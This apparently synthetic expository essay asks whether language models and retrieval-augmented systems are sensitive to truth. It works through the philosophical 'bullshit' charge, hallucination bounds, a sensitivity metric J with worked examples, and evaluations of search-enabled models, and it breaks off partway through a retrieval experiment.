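# Are language model systems with search, citation and checking tools sensitive to truth?

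## The language model, the system around it and the charge of indifference to truth

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to find out who won a match, what a drug does or when a law came into force. Some philosophers think this use rests on a misunderstanding. Their objection, the indifference charge, is that a language model produces statements without regard to whether they are true.

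Language models are now seldom used alone, and the charge of indifference to truth could be fair to a bare model but not to a system, or the reverse. A bare model answers from its weights (the numbers set during training), with no search, documents or tools. A system is the model together with the parts that find sources, attach citations and check claims before an answer reaches the user.

### How a bare model produces a sentence

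A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness among the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process repeats for each token in the answer.

The probabilities come from training. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing false output, gives the usual objective for the first and largest stage, known as pretraining:

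$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here x is a text from the training collection D, x_i is its i-th token, x_{<i} is everything before that token, and θ denotes the weights. The expression is a penalty. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that token is about 0.1, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

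Every term in that formula concerns text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements in the training data have no "true" or "false" labels, and that the model has to approximate the overall pattern of language from fluent examples. Training on a false sentence adjusts the weights in the same way as training on a true one.

The output is connected to truth through the text the model learned from. People write that the capital of France is Paris far more often than they write that it is Berlin, so a model that has learned what people write will complete the sentence correctly. The model is less reliable on facts that this text rarely mentions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to respond only if it knew.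 In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model had learned that a date belongs in that position but not which date, so the same procedure that produces "Paris" produced wrong dates.

The field calls such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and there is a proof that pretraining pushes models towards them even if every sentence in the training text is true. It appears in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published. The trick is to turn the generator into a judge. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random, and count the model as calling a statement valid whenever the probability it gives that statement exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.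 Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the chance that the model generates an error. The term err_iiv is the rate at which the model, used as a judge, misclassifies the pile ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of erroneous ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must get many wrong when it generates them.

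In a simplified setting, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear in the text many times. A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, since it would then make no errors. But it would predict human text poorly, and pretraining selects against that.

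Developers then train the model further, partly to remove these errors, and this has a larger effect than the phrase "next-word predictor" suggests. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time, was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. The older model scores higher on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly. But of the questions each model did answer, the older one got about 24% right and the newer one about 46%. The truth-sensitivity of a system is the degree to which it asserts a claim more often when the claim is true than when it is false. These figures do not measure truth-sensitivity directly, but they suggest that models can differ in it for reasons unrelated to search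 engines.

### One factual question through a system

Google's documentation for its Gemini models, in a copy from October 2026, traces how a model handles the question "Who won the euro 2024?" The model receives the question along with a setting that makes a search tool available. It first outputs a short note that it needs the result of the final, then a search call containing the words "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The model produces those words token by token, like any other text.

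A search engine now runs the query. Retrieval means finding passages in a database or on the web and placing them in the model's input. The model's weights stay the same, but its input now contains several passages about a football match as well as the question. The probability of each next token depends on all the text before it, so a passage reporting a Spanish win can make the model much more likely to begin its answer with "Spain".

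The model then writes the answer. In Google's example, the first sentence of the answer is that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final, and the second is that this was Spain's record fourth European title. The response also includes citations, which in this format are annotations that link part of the answer to a web address. One links the first sentence to an Al Jazeera page, and the other links the second to a page from UEFA, which runs the tournament. The user's application receives the text and links together and can display them in any way.

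Anthropic describes much the same order of events for Claude. Claude can search several times within one request, and the model determines when to search, typically when a question depends on recent or changing information or on something outside the training data. Google similarly says that the search runs "if needed". A product that offers search may therefore still answer a given question from the weights alone, as a bare model would, because the model's output didn't request a search.

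Google's outline has no separate test between drafting an answer and returning it. Some systems add a checker, a component that tests a claim by search, computation or proof and can block or change the answer before release. For the Euro answer, a checker might run a new search on the sentence about the fourth title and hold the answer back if the results contradicted it.

Much cruder checks can also have an effect. Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice, independently, and then had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. Across 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers. It would probably have stopped the three birthdays, since they differ. But the procedure uses no source outside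 the model, so it would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

Even for the simple football question, the score in the answer depends on the actual score only if someone reported the match correctly, the search returns that report, and the model's draft follows the report where its weights alone would have produced a different score. The citations and the checker come later and may or may not catch an earlier failure.

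### What the charge says

The idea of indifference comes from *On Bullshit*, an essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, first published in 1986, which tries to say what bullshit is and how it differs from lying. Its central example is a story told by Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. When he called after she had her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and said that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that anyone could be so humourless, but he takes the complaint at face value. Pascal's fault, as this Wittgenstein sees it, is that she described how things were without trying to get it right, and Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. It differs from lying, since Pascal did feel bad, and from making a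 careless mistake.

On Frankfurt's account, a liar pays more attention to the truth than a bullshitter does. A liar must think he knows what is true and steer his listener away from it, while a bullshitter picks his statements to suit some other purpose, so they can be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still defective because of how it was made. A run of correct answers therefore does not by itself refute the charge of indifference to truth. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, a review of Frankfurt's book, applies the idea to a president's statement and tests for bullshit by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it had been false.

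Frankfurt's account also requires the bullshitter to hide that he has no central interest in whether what he says is true. He wants his audience to think that he is trying to report the facts. This condition makes the account hard to apply to a machine, because hiding something takes an intention, and it is far from clear that a language model has any.

*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, deals with this by splitting the concept. It defines bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Bullshit is hard if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, and soft if he doesn't. Only hard bullshit thus keeps Frankfurt's condition about hiding. Pascal's remark to Wittgenstein fits the soft definition, since nobody supposes that she was trying to fool him about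 her expertise on dogs.

The soft definition requires only a lack of concern for truth, so it can apply to a machine. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths and so counts as indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they argue, these should be sought in its design, and it is designed to produce a likely and convincing continuation of a text, which is true only so far as true sentences happen to be likely ones. They also suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, because its function is to sound like a person with something to say. That step depends on contested views about whether a function can amount to an intention.

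The first half of the argument is easy to establish, but it also applies to a rock, which has no intention to convey truths and which nobody calls a bullshitter. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion, and that its makers designed it to. The charge therefore rests only partly on the absence of concern for truth, and also depends on the kind of output and on what the machine is for. A critic can still say that indifference, properly speaking, is an attitude, which a thing without attitudes cannot have.

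Some readers made that complaint at once. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post by the linguist Mark Liberman, discussed the paper alongside Frankfurt's essay. A commenter objected that language models, unlike bullshitters, have no motives, while the companies that sell them do have motives and are plain liars if they misrepresent the product. Liberman agreed about the motives and proposed calling the output "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", a phrase that doesn't specify whose proxy the model is.

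Apart from the dispute over attitudes, the charge raises a question that evidence could bear on, which is whether the output would have been different if the facts had been different. For a bare model asked for an obscure birthday, the answer seems to be no. Kalai could have been born in any month, and the model would have offered the same spread of dates as long as the training text didn't mention his birthday. Bare models invent references in much the same way. The answer is less clear for the capital of France, since a different capital would have led to different books and newspapers, and so to different weights.

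The case for soft bullshit relies heavily on describing the bare model as a device for producing likely text. That description leaves out the other parts of a system. A search engine can bring in a report written after training ended, a citation links a sentence to a page that a reader can open, and a checker can block a sentence even when it is likely under the model. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that connecting a model to a database makes the difference. But even if the charge holds for the bare model, whether it holds for the whole system is open to argument and, in large part, to measurement.

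## How to test whether a system's answers depend on the truth

The most familiar score for a question-answering system is accuracy, the share of claims it gets right. A system can have high accuracy without being sensitive to truth at all. Suppose a test contains 1,000 claims, 950 of them true, and a system has to affirm or reject each one. A system that affirms everything scores 95%. A second system is better at telling true claims from false ones. It affirms 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so it gets 855 true claims and 45 false ones right and scores 90%. The second system scores lower, even though the first would have given the same answers if every claim in the test had been false.

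Philosophers have a similar notion, which they call reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a theory whose simplest version counts a way of forming beliefs as reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. By that definition, affirming every claim is reliable wherever most claims are true. In a 1976 paper, Alvin Goldman, perhaps the theory's most influential proponent, added the requirement that a reliable process would also produce true beliefs in relevant situations that did not occur. That leaves open which situations are relevant and what has to happen in them.

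### Tracking and safety

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gave an influential answer. A person knows a claim p if p is true, she believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If p were not true, she would not believe p.
- If p were true, she would believe p.

When both conditions hold, her belief "tracks the truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the example of someone who believes there is a tree in her garden. If nobody had planted a tree there, she would not believe there was one. Only situations close to the actual one count, so it doesn't matter that a mad scientist could in principle feed her brain images of a tree.

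The condition that she would believe p if p were true requires more than that p is true and she believes it. Nozick illustrates this with a case from Gilbert Harman. An assassin kills a dictator, the newspapers print the story, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One man reads the first edition and misses the denials. His belief is true, but he would have given it up if he had heard them. A search system that happens to return the first edition is in much the same position, because its correct answer depends on having missed the denials.

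In 1999, Ernest Sosa proposed a rival to Nozick's main condition, now known as sensitivity, which concerns what a person would believe if p were false. Sosa's condition, called safety, requires that if she were to believe p, p would be true. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) describes a safe belief as a true one that could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock provides a simple example of an unsafe belief. At noon, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier and correctly believes that it is noon. If he had looked a few minutes sooner, he would have been wrong.

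A belief can be safe without being sensitive. In an example that Pritchard takes from Sosa, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his high-rise and believes a few moments later that it is in the basement. The chute has never failed, so his belief is safe. But it isn't sensitive, because he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged. Intuitively, Ernie knows where his rubbish is, and Pritchard regards this as a serious though not fatal problem for the view that knowledge requires sensitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject this requirement, mainly because it leads to odd conclusions, such as that someone can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon.

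This counts against sensitivity as a theory of knowledge. The charge of indifference to truth is narrower. It concerns whether the output would have been different if the facts had been different, so sensitivity is the right condition for testing it. A bare model that gives Paris as the capital of France resembles Ernie. Its answer is safe because capitals rarely change, but if France had moved its government yesterday, the model would still answer Paris.

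A belief can be very likely to be right without depending on the truth, as Pritchard's lottery example shows. Lottie and Luttie each hold a losing ticket in a lottery with odds of a million to one. Lottie concludes from the odds alone that she has lost, while Luttie reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Newspapers probably misprint results more often than once in a million, so Lottie is less likely to be wrong. But Lottie would have believed she had lost even if she had won, and Luttie would not. The system that affirms everything is like Lottie, because it would give the same answer whether or not the claim was true. Pritchard argues that safety can also explain the difference between Lottie and Luttie, since only a few balls would have had to fall differently for Lottie to be wrong.

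### A number for sensitivity

Nozick's two conditions suggest a simple measure. Take a class of claims, and compare how often a system asserts the true ones with how often it asserts the false ones:

$$J = P(\text{asserts } p \mid p \text{ is true}) - P(\text{asserts } p \mid p \text{ is false})$$

J runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 for the system that affirms everything (1 − 1) and for a system that never asserts anything (0 − 0). For the discriminating system in the opening example, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a system's two rates stay the same, changing the share of true claims in the test doesn't change J, but it can change accuracy.

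On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so accuracy and J rank systems the same way. Kalai and colleagues used such an even mix in their proof about hallucination. A model judging the claims in that mix has a misclassification rate of (1 − J)/2. By their bound, its error rate in generation is then at least 1 − J, minus the two correction terms. Where those terms are small, as with birthdays, a J near 0 means that nearly every generated answer is wrong.

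In J, "I don't know" counts as not asserting p. A system that answers yes or no at random and a system that always says it doesn't know both have a J of 0. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank, the first system gets 50% and the second gets 0%.

J is a statistical analogue of Nozick's conditions, but it measures frequencies across a class of claims, while his conditions concern what would have happened to a single belief in other circumstances. Some philosophers would object to this change. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) explains that Pritchard does not mean "could not easily have been false" as a statement about chances, since a belief can be very probably true and still fail this condition. The paper argues, however, that his approach has no advantage over one based on probability.

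A test can also cover mathematics, by mixing true sums with false ones and counting how often a system asserts each. Nozick's sensitivity condition does not apply there, because it concerns what someone would believe if a claim were false, and there is no possible situation in which 7 + 5 is not 12. Nozick therefore restricted the condition to claims that could have been false.

### Where a system's sensitivity comes from

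Suppose a user asks a system with a search tool whether p is true. Its answer can depend on a passage that the search returned or on the model's weights, which for convenience we can call its memory. The chances involved are:

- h, that the search finds a relevant passage;
- f, that the answer follows the passage once found;
- a and b, that the passage states p when p is true (a) and when p is false (b);
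- r₁ and r₀, that the model asserts p from memory when p is true (r₁) and when p is false (r₀).

A passage determines the answer with probability hf, and memory does so the rest of the time, with probability 1 − hf. The two rates of assertion are therefore

$$P(\text{asserts } p \mid p \text{ true}) = hf\,a + (1-hf)\,r_1$$

$$P(\text{asserts } p \mid p \text{ false}) = hf\,b + (1-hf)\,r_0$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

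$$J = hf(a-b) + (1-hf)(r_1-r_0)$$

So J is a weighted average of how well the sources separate truth from falsehood (a − b) and how well the model's memory does (r₁ − r₀). Search raises J only where the sources separate the two better than the memory they replace.

The derivation assumes that the chances h and f do not depend on whether p is true or on what the passage states. It also assumes that the model's memory is as good on questions where the search fails, or where the answer ignores the passage, as on the rest. An answer that follows a passage must assert p exactly when the passage does, and an answer that ignores the passage must be the same as it would have been without it. The formula also leaves out any checker, which would raise J if it blocked false claims more often than true ones.

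As an invented example, let h = 0.9, f = 0.8, a = 0.95, b = 0.10 and r₁ = r₀ = 0.7. The model's memory is then useless for this kind of claim, because it produces p 70% of the time whether p is true or false. The passage determines the answer in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases.

| | p is true | p is false | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| System with search | 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.88 | 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.268 | 0.612 |

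The system is quite sensitive to truth, even though the model at its centre is not sensitive at all on these claims. The system also asserts more than a quarter (0.268) of the false claims put to it. Most of those assertions (0.196 of the 0.268) come from memory, when the search found nothing or the answer did not use what it found.

These figures assume that a search is as likely to find relevant evidence when a claim is false as when it is true, which is often wrong for news. Many outlets report a bridge collapse, but hardly any publish an article saying that a bridge is still standing, so a search about a false rumour of a collapse may return nothing relevant. Suppose h is 0.9 when the claim is true but only 0.2 when it is false, with everything else as before. The system would then assert 60% of false claims, and J would fall from about 0.61 to 0.28.

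Other assumptions can fail less visibly. Obscure subjects tend to have few web pages and little training text, so search may fail on the same questions where the model's memory is weakest. A model may also follow a passage more readily when it agrees with what the model would have answered anyway. Experimenters can test for this by altering documents.

### What a listener can learn

J describes the system, and Bayes' rule turns it into something a listener can use. Imagine a listener who thinks p is 50% likely and then sees the system from the illustration assert it. Her new probability should be

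$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.268} \approx 0.77$$

If the system does not assert p, the same calculation lowers her probability for p to about 14%. The bare model's answer would give her no evidence about p, however fluent it was. Her probability would stay at 50% whether or not the model asserted p, since 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.5.

The philosopher Ethan Landes (2025) makes the same point in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* with the example of a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. When this friend reports three hours of sleep, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept for more than three. But if he has no idea how long he slept and picks three because it sounds low, no one can infer anything about his sleep from the report.

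A consistent liar has a negative J. If he asserts a claim 10% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, his J is −0.8, and a listener who knows this should lower her confidence in the claim from 50% to 10% when he asserts it. Someone whose assertions don't depend on the facts has a J of 0, and knowing more about his habits doesn't help the listener. Landes puts language models in this second group. He adds that a listener can still learn from them about things within her "epistemic reach", meaning things she could find out for herself. She can run code that a model wrote, or think through an argument it produced. She then learns from her own check, and the model's assertion only suggested where to look.

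A test should report the rates at which a system asserts true claims and false claims, not just J, the difference between them. How far a listener should update on an assertion depends on the ratio of the two rates, which can vary widely between systems with the same J. If a system asserts 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones, its J is only 0.09, but its assertion should move a listener from 50% confidence in a claim to 91%. If a system asserts 95% of true claims and 86% of false ones, its J is also 0.09, but its assertion should move the same listener only to about 52%.

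### What the bare model contributes

In the illustration, r₁ equals r₀. That is reasonable for an obscure birthday or an event after training ended, but it would understate how well a bare model does on long-settled facts. The training text names capital cities correctly far more often than not, so for them r₁ is well above r₀. Landes's view that these models are only bullshitting is too sweeping here, because a listener who had never heard of France would learn something from the answer "Paris".

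Suppose r₁ is 0.95 and r₀ is 0.15 for some class of well-known facts. The bare model then has a J of 0.80. Adding the search tool from the earlier example raises J only to about 0.84. Search would lower J if the sources were poor enough.

Memory helps only where the training text separates true claims from false ones and the model has learned the difference. Kalai and colleagues contrast spelling, where a model can learn to tell valid statements from errors, with birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model can also fit an existing pattern badly. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the correct answer, one, could be found by counting the letters in the question.

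Repetition is also a poor guide to truth when many people repeat the same mistake. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that a statement's probability under a model reflects how often similar statements appear in the training text, and that frequently repeated statements can be false. For popular myths, r₀ could exceed r₁. The bare model's J would then be negative, like the liar's, and a listener who didn't know she was asking about a myth would end up with less accurate beliefs.

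How much a settled fact counts in a bare model's favour also depends on what we include in its method, because Nozick's conditions apply to a belief formed by a particular method. If the method includes training, a different French capital would have led to different weights and so to a different answer. If the method is only the trained model, the weights are fixed and no change in the facts can alter its answer. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the disagreement over whether a bare model is indifferent to truth arises because people have different ones in mind.

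Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes "derivative answerability" from "live answerability". A model trained on text can have the first, because people corrected one another's errors before training and the corrections left traces in what they wrote. The second requires a way for a new discrepancy to reach the current output, such as retrieval, a sensor or the result of running code. For example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards would expose an error, or from a model trained on text, because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases, but only the instrument's reading would have been different if the sample had contained a different amount of lead.

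### Why a test has to vary the facts or the sources

An ordinary test of factual questions keeps the facts fixed. Each question has one right answer, and the tester counts how often the system gives it. This roughly measures how often the system asserts p when p is true. It doesn't measure how often the system would assert p if p were false, and calculating J requires both rates.

The easiest remedy is to include enough false claims in the test as well as true ones. The 1,000-claim test at the start had only 50 false claims. With that few, if a system's real rate of asserting false claims is 10%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about four percentage points either way. The false claims also need to look like the true ones. A wrong date of birth is a fair test, but a model could reject a claim that someone was born on 45 March without knowing anything about the person.

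To test whether a system's answers depend on current facts or only on what the model learned in training, the facts have to change while the weights stay the same. A test that mixes true and false claims can't make this distinction. A tester can ask who holds an office, then ask again after an election has changed the answer. The change won't affect the answers of a model without tools, however well it did the first time, but it may affect those of a system with search. To avoid the wait, a tester can build a small database of invented facts, let the system search it, then change some of the entries and repeat the questions.

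Changing the text of a passage is even quicker, but it only tests whether the answer follows the passage. If a tester edits a report so that the other team won the final, and the answer changes to match, that is evidence about f but not about a and b, which depend on whether real sources report real events correctly. To estimate a and b, the tester has to compare what the search returns with an independent record of what happened. The remaining quantities are easier to estimate. The tester can estimate h by counting how often the search returns something relevant, and r₁ and r₀ by switching the search off.

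No single value of J will describe a product. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that even a percentage of true outputs makes little sense for a chatbot, because the figure changes with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. He also doubts that people can test a chatbot on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label found in only a handful of philosophy papers. Throughout 2023, when he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the thesis directly, it replied that it had no information. If he first asked about a related, much-discussed argument, it could answer that question well and then produce several, often terrible, paragraphs about the thesis. In one exchange it named the thesis after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

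Magnus takes this as a reason to step back from measurement. A more modest conclusion is that a value of J holds for a stated system, class of claims and way of asking. Within those limits, the formula can be tested by measuring h, f, a, b, r₁ and r₀ separately, using them to predict J, and comparing the prediction with the J measured for the whole system. If the two differ by more than sampling error, at least one of the formula's assumptions is false for that system.

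## Retrieval: when found text changes the answer and when it does not

A search tool changes an answer only if the search finds a relevant passage (with probability h in the formula for J) and the answer then follows it (with probability f). The retriever, which picks the passages, largely determines h, and the model that reads them determines f.

### How a system finds passages and uses them

Most accounts of retrieval start from a system that Lewis, Perez and colleagues described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG, is now the name for the whole family of methods.

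The work begins before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into pieces of 100 words, which gave them 21 million passages. A program called an encoder then turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. Earlier training had adjusted the two encoders so that a question's vector lines up with the vectors of passages that contain its answer. The score of a passage is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), and the retriever converts scores into probabilities:

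$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Here x is the question, z is a passage, **q**(x) and **d**(z) are their vectors, and η is the retriever's weights. The exponential gives a passage about 2.7 times the probability of one whose score is lower by 1. The system keeps only the k passages with the highest scores, where k might be 5 or 10.

It then joins the question to each of these passages in turn and gives the result to a language model, which computes how likely each possible answer y is. The overall probability of an answer is a weighted sum:

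$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The product on the right is the usual next-token calculation for an answer of N tokens, with the passage z added to the input. Here θ stands for the language model's weights. Suppose a search on the Euro 2024 final returns a match report with probability 0.6, a history of the tournament with probability 0.3 and a preview that predicts an England win with probability 0.1. If the model answers "Spain" with probability 0.95 given the report, 0.9 given the history and 0.2 given the preview, the total probability of "Spain" is 0.57 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.86.

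In this version, one passage at a time accounts for the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that repeats the sum at every token, so that different passages can supply different words. They had it write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway from five passages. One passage dominated as the model began the title "A Farewell to Arms", and another as it began "The Sun Also Rises". After the first token of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others. The same language model without passages could finish the second title from the words "The Sun". One word of an answer can therefore come from a passage and the next from the model's memory, so the single chance f in the formula for J is a simplification.

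In the weighted sum, a passage's weight depends on how well it matches the question, not on whether it is correct. But training gave this system a closer link to truth than pretraining does. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the language model together on questions with known answers, and penalised them for giving the known answer a low probability. They didn't mark which passages were useful, but the retriever learned to favour passages from which the model could produce the right answer, because that reduced the penalty.

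The researchers replaced the retriever with an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, the proportion of exactly right answers fell from 44% to about 32%. On FEVER, a test in which a system judges claims against Wikipedia, the older method did slightly better, perhaps because those claims are full of names. FEVER also allows a rough estimate of h, because human annotators marked which articles contain the evidence. The top passage came from one of those articles in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. These figures overstate h, because a 100-word passage from the right article may lack the relevant sentence.

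### Systems that run their own searches

The 2020 system searched once for every question. Later designs dropped the weighted sum, and then the fixed search. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a 2021 design, FiD, that puts all the passages into the model together. The retriever still selects the passages, but how much each one counts now depends on calculations inside the model instead of the retriever's probabilities. This makes it harder to establish which passage produced a sentence, or whether a citation names that passage.

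In current products, the model itself issues the searches, as in the Euro 2024 example. It can also rewrite a failed query or open a page to read more. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* that its model can chain together dozens of tool calls, both in sequence and in parallel.

Some questions take several searches, each depending on the one before. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, includes 1,884 questions meant for systems with search. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to a drug, and identifies the drug only by its number in a database. A system has to find the drug's name before it can look for the date. If it settles on the wrong drug, every page it reads afterwards may be accurate and the answer will still be wrong. The chance of an error grows with each search.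 If a question takes three searches and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time.

Searching more doesn't reliably help. Models in the FACTS test averaged from about 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.39 and got 83.8% of questions right, the best result, while GPT-5.1 averaged nearly as many, 3.34, and got 62.4% right. Grok 4 Fast searched the most, averaging 4.74, and got 67.3%. All the models used the same search engine, so the differences must come from their queries and how they used the results.

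### The same model with search on and off

To find out what search adds, a tester should give the same model the same questions with and without the tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, reports such a comparison. The prompts come from two public collections. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's older model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and another copy of o3 looked them up on the web and marked them true, false or unsure. OpenAI published the share of claims with errors in two charts, one with browsing enabled and one with browsing disabled.

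| | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced the error rate in every row. For both models, it cut the rate by about three quarters on biographies, but by only between a quarter and a little under a half on the LongFact questions. Biographies consist largely of dates, posts and places. Models without tools do worst on facts of this kind, and a web page can supply them.

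In all three rows of the table, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing, so on these questions the change of model mattered more than the tool. But newer models aren't always better without search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* reproduces a passage from *Nature* that gives the older GPT-4o's offline error rate on LongFact objects as 1.1%, lower than the rates of both models in the table.

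These numbers have three limitations. "Browsing on" means that the model could choose to search, so the figures include any answers it gave without searching. A model can also lower its share of false claims by making fewer risky ones, and the table doesn't show how much each answer left out. Finally, the grader looked up claims on the same web that the browsing model had read, so if both found the same mistaken page, the grader would pass the error and make search look better than it is.

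Real questions seem to be harder as well. When the models answered prompts typical of ChatGPT use with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. The model that graded these answers agreed with human reviewers about 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

These models are also no longer current, because OpenAI has released newer ones, including the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged, which is different from comparing error rates with the tool on and off.

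The FACTS tests cover many more models, but they don't allow the same comparison, because the part without search and the part with search use different questions. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% of questions right without search and 73.2% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.2% and 63.9%. Neither gap shows how much search helped the model.

The measured gain from search also depends heavily on how the testers chose the questions. They removed from the search part every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search, so that model's score without the tool would be close to zero by construction. With the tool, it got 60%. For one group of the questions, before any such filter, Cheng and colleagues report that Gemini models available at the time got 30% right with search off and 38% with search on. The gains of about 60 points and 8 points can both be accurate, because the first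 was measured only on questions the model had failed to answer from memory.

None of these tests measures how often a system accepts false claims, so they can't be used to calculate J. The FEVER test does include false claims, and Lewis and colleagues ran it on BART, the language model inside their system, with and without retrieval. BART alone correctly judged whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim 81.1% of the time, and the full system did so 89.5% of the time. If supported and refuted claims were equally common, J would be about 0.62 without retrieval and 0.79 with it. BART is tiny by current standards, so these values matter little now. But the comparison is the right kind, and unfortunately the much newer tests don't repeat it.

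### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

Turning search on and off shows the combined effect of h and f. To isolate f, testers change the documents and see whether the answer changes.

Lewis and colleagues swapped the whole collection of text that a model searched, without changing the model's weights. They listed 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the model who held each one, first with a copy of Wikipedia from the earlier date and then with one from the later date.

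| | Names the 2016 leader | Names the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Wikipedia | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 12% | 68% |

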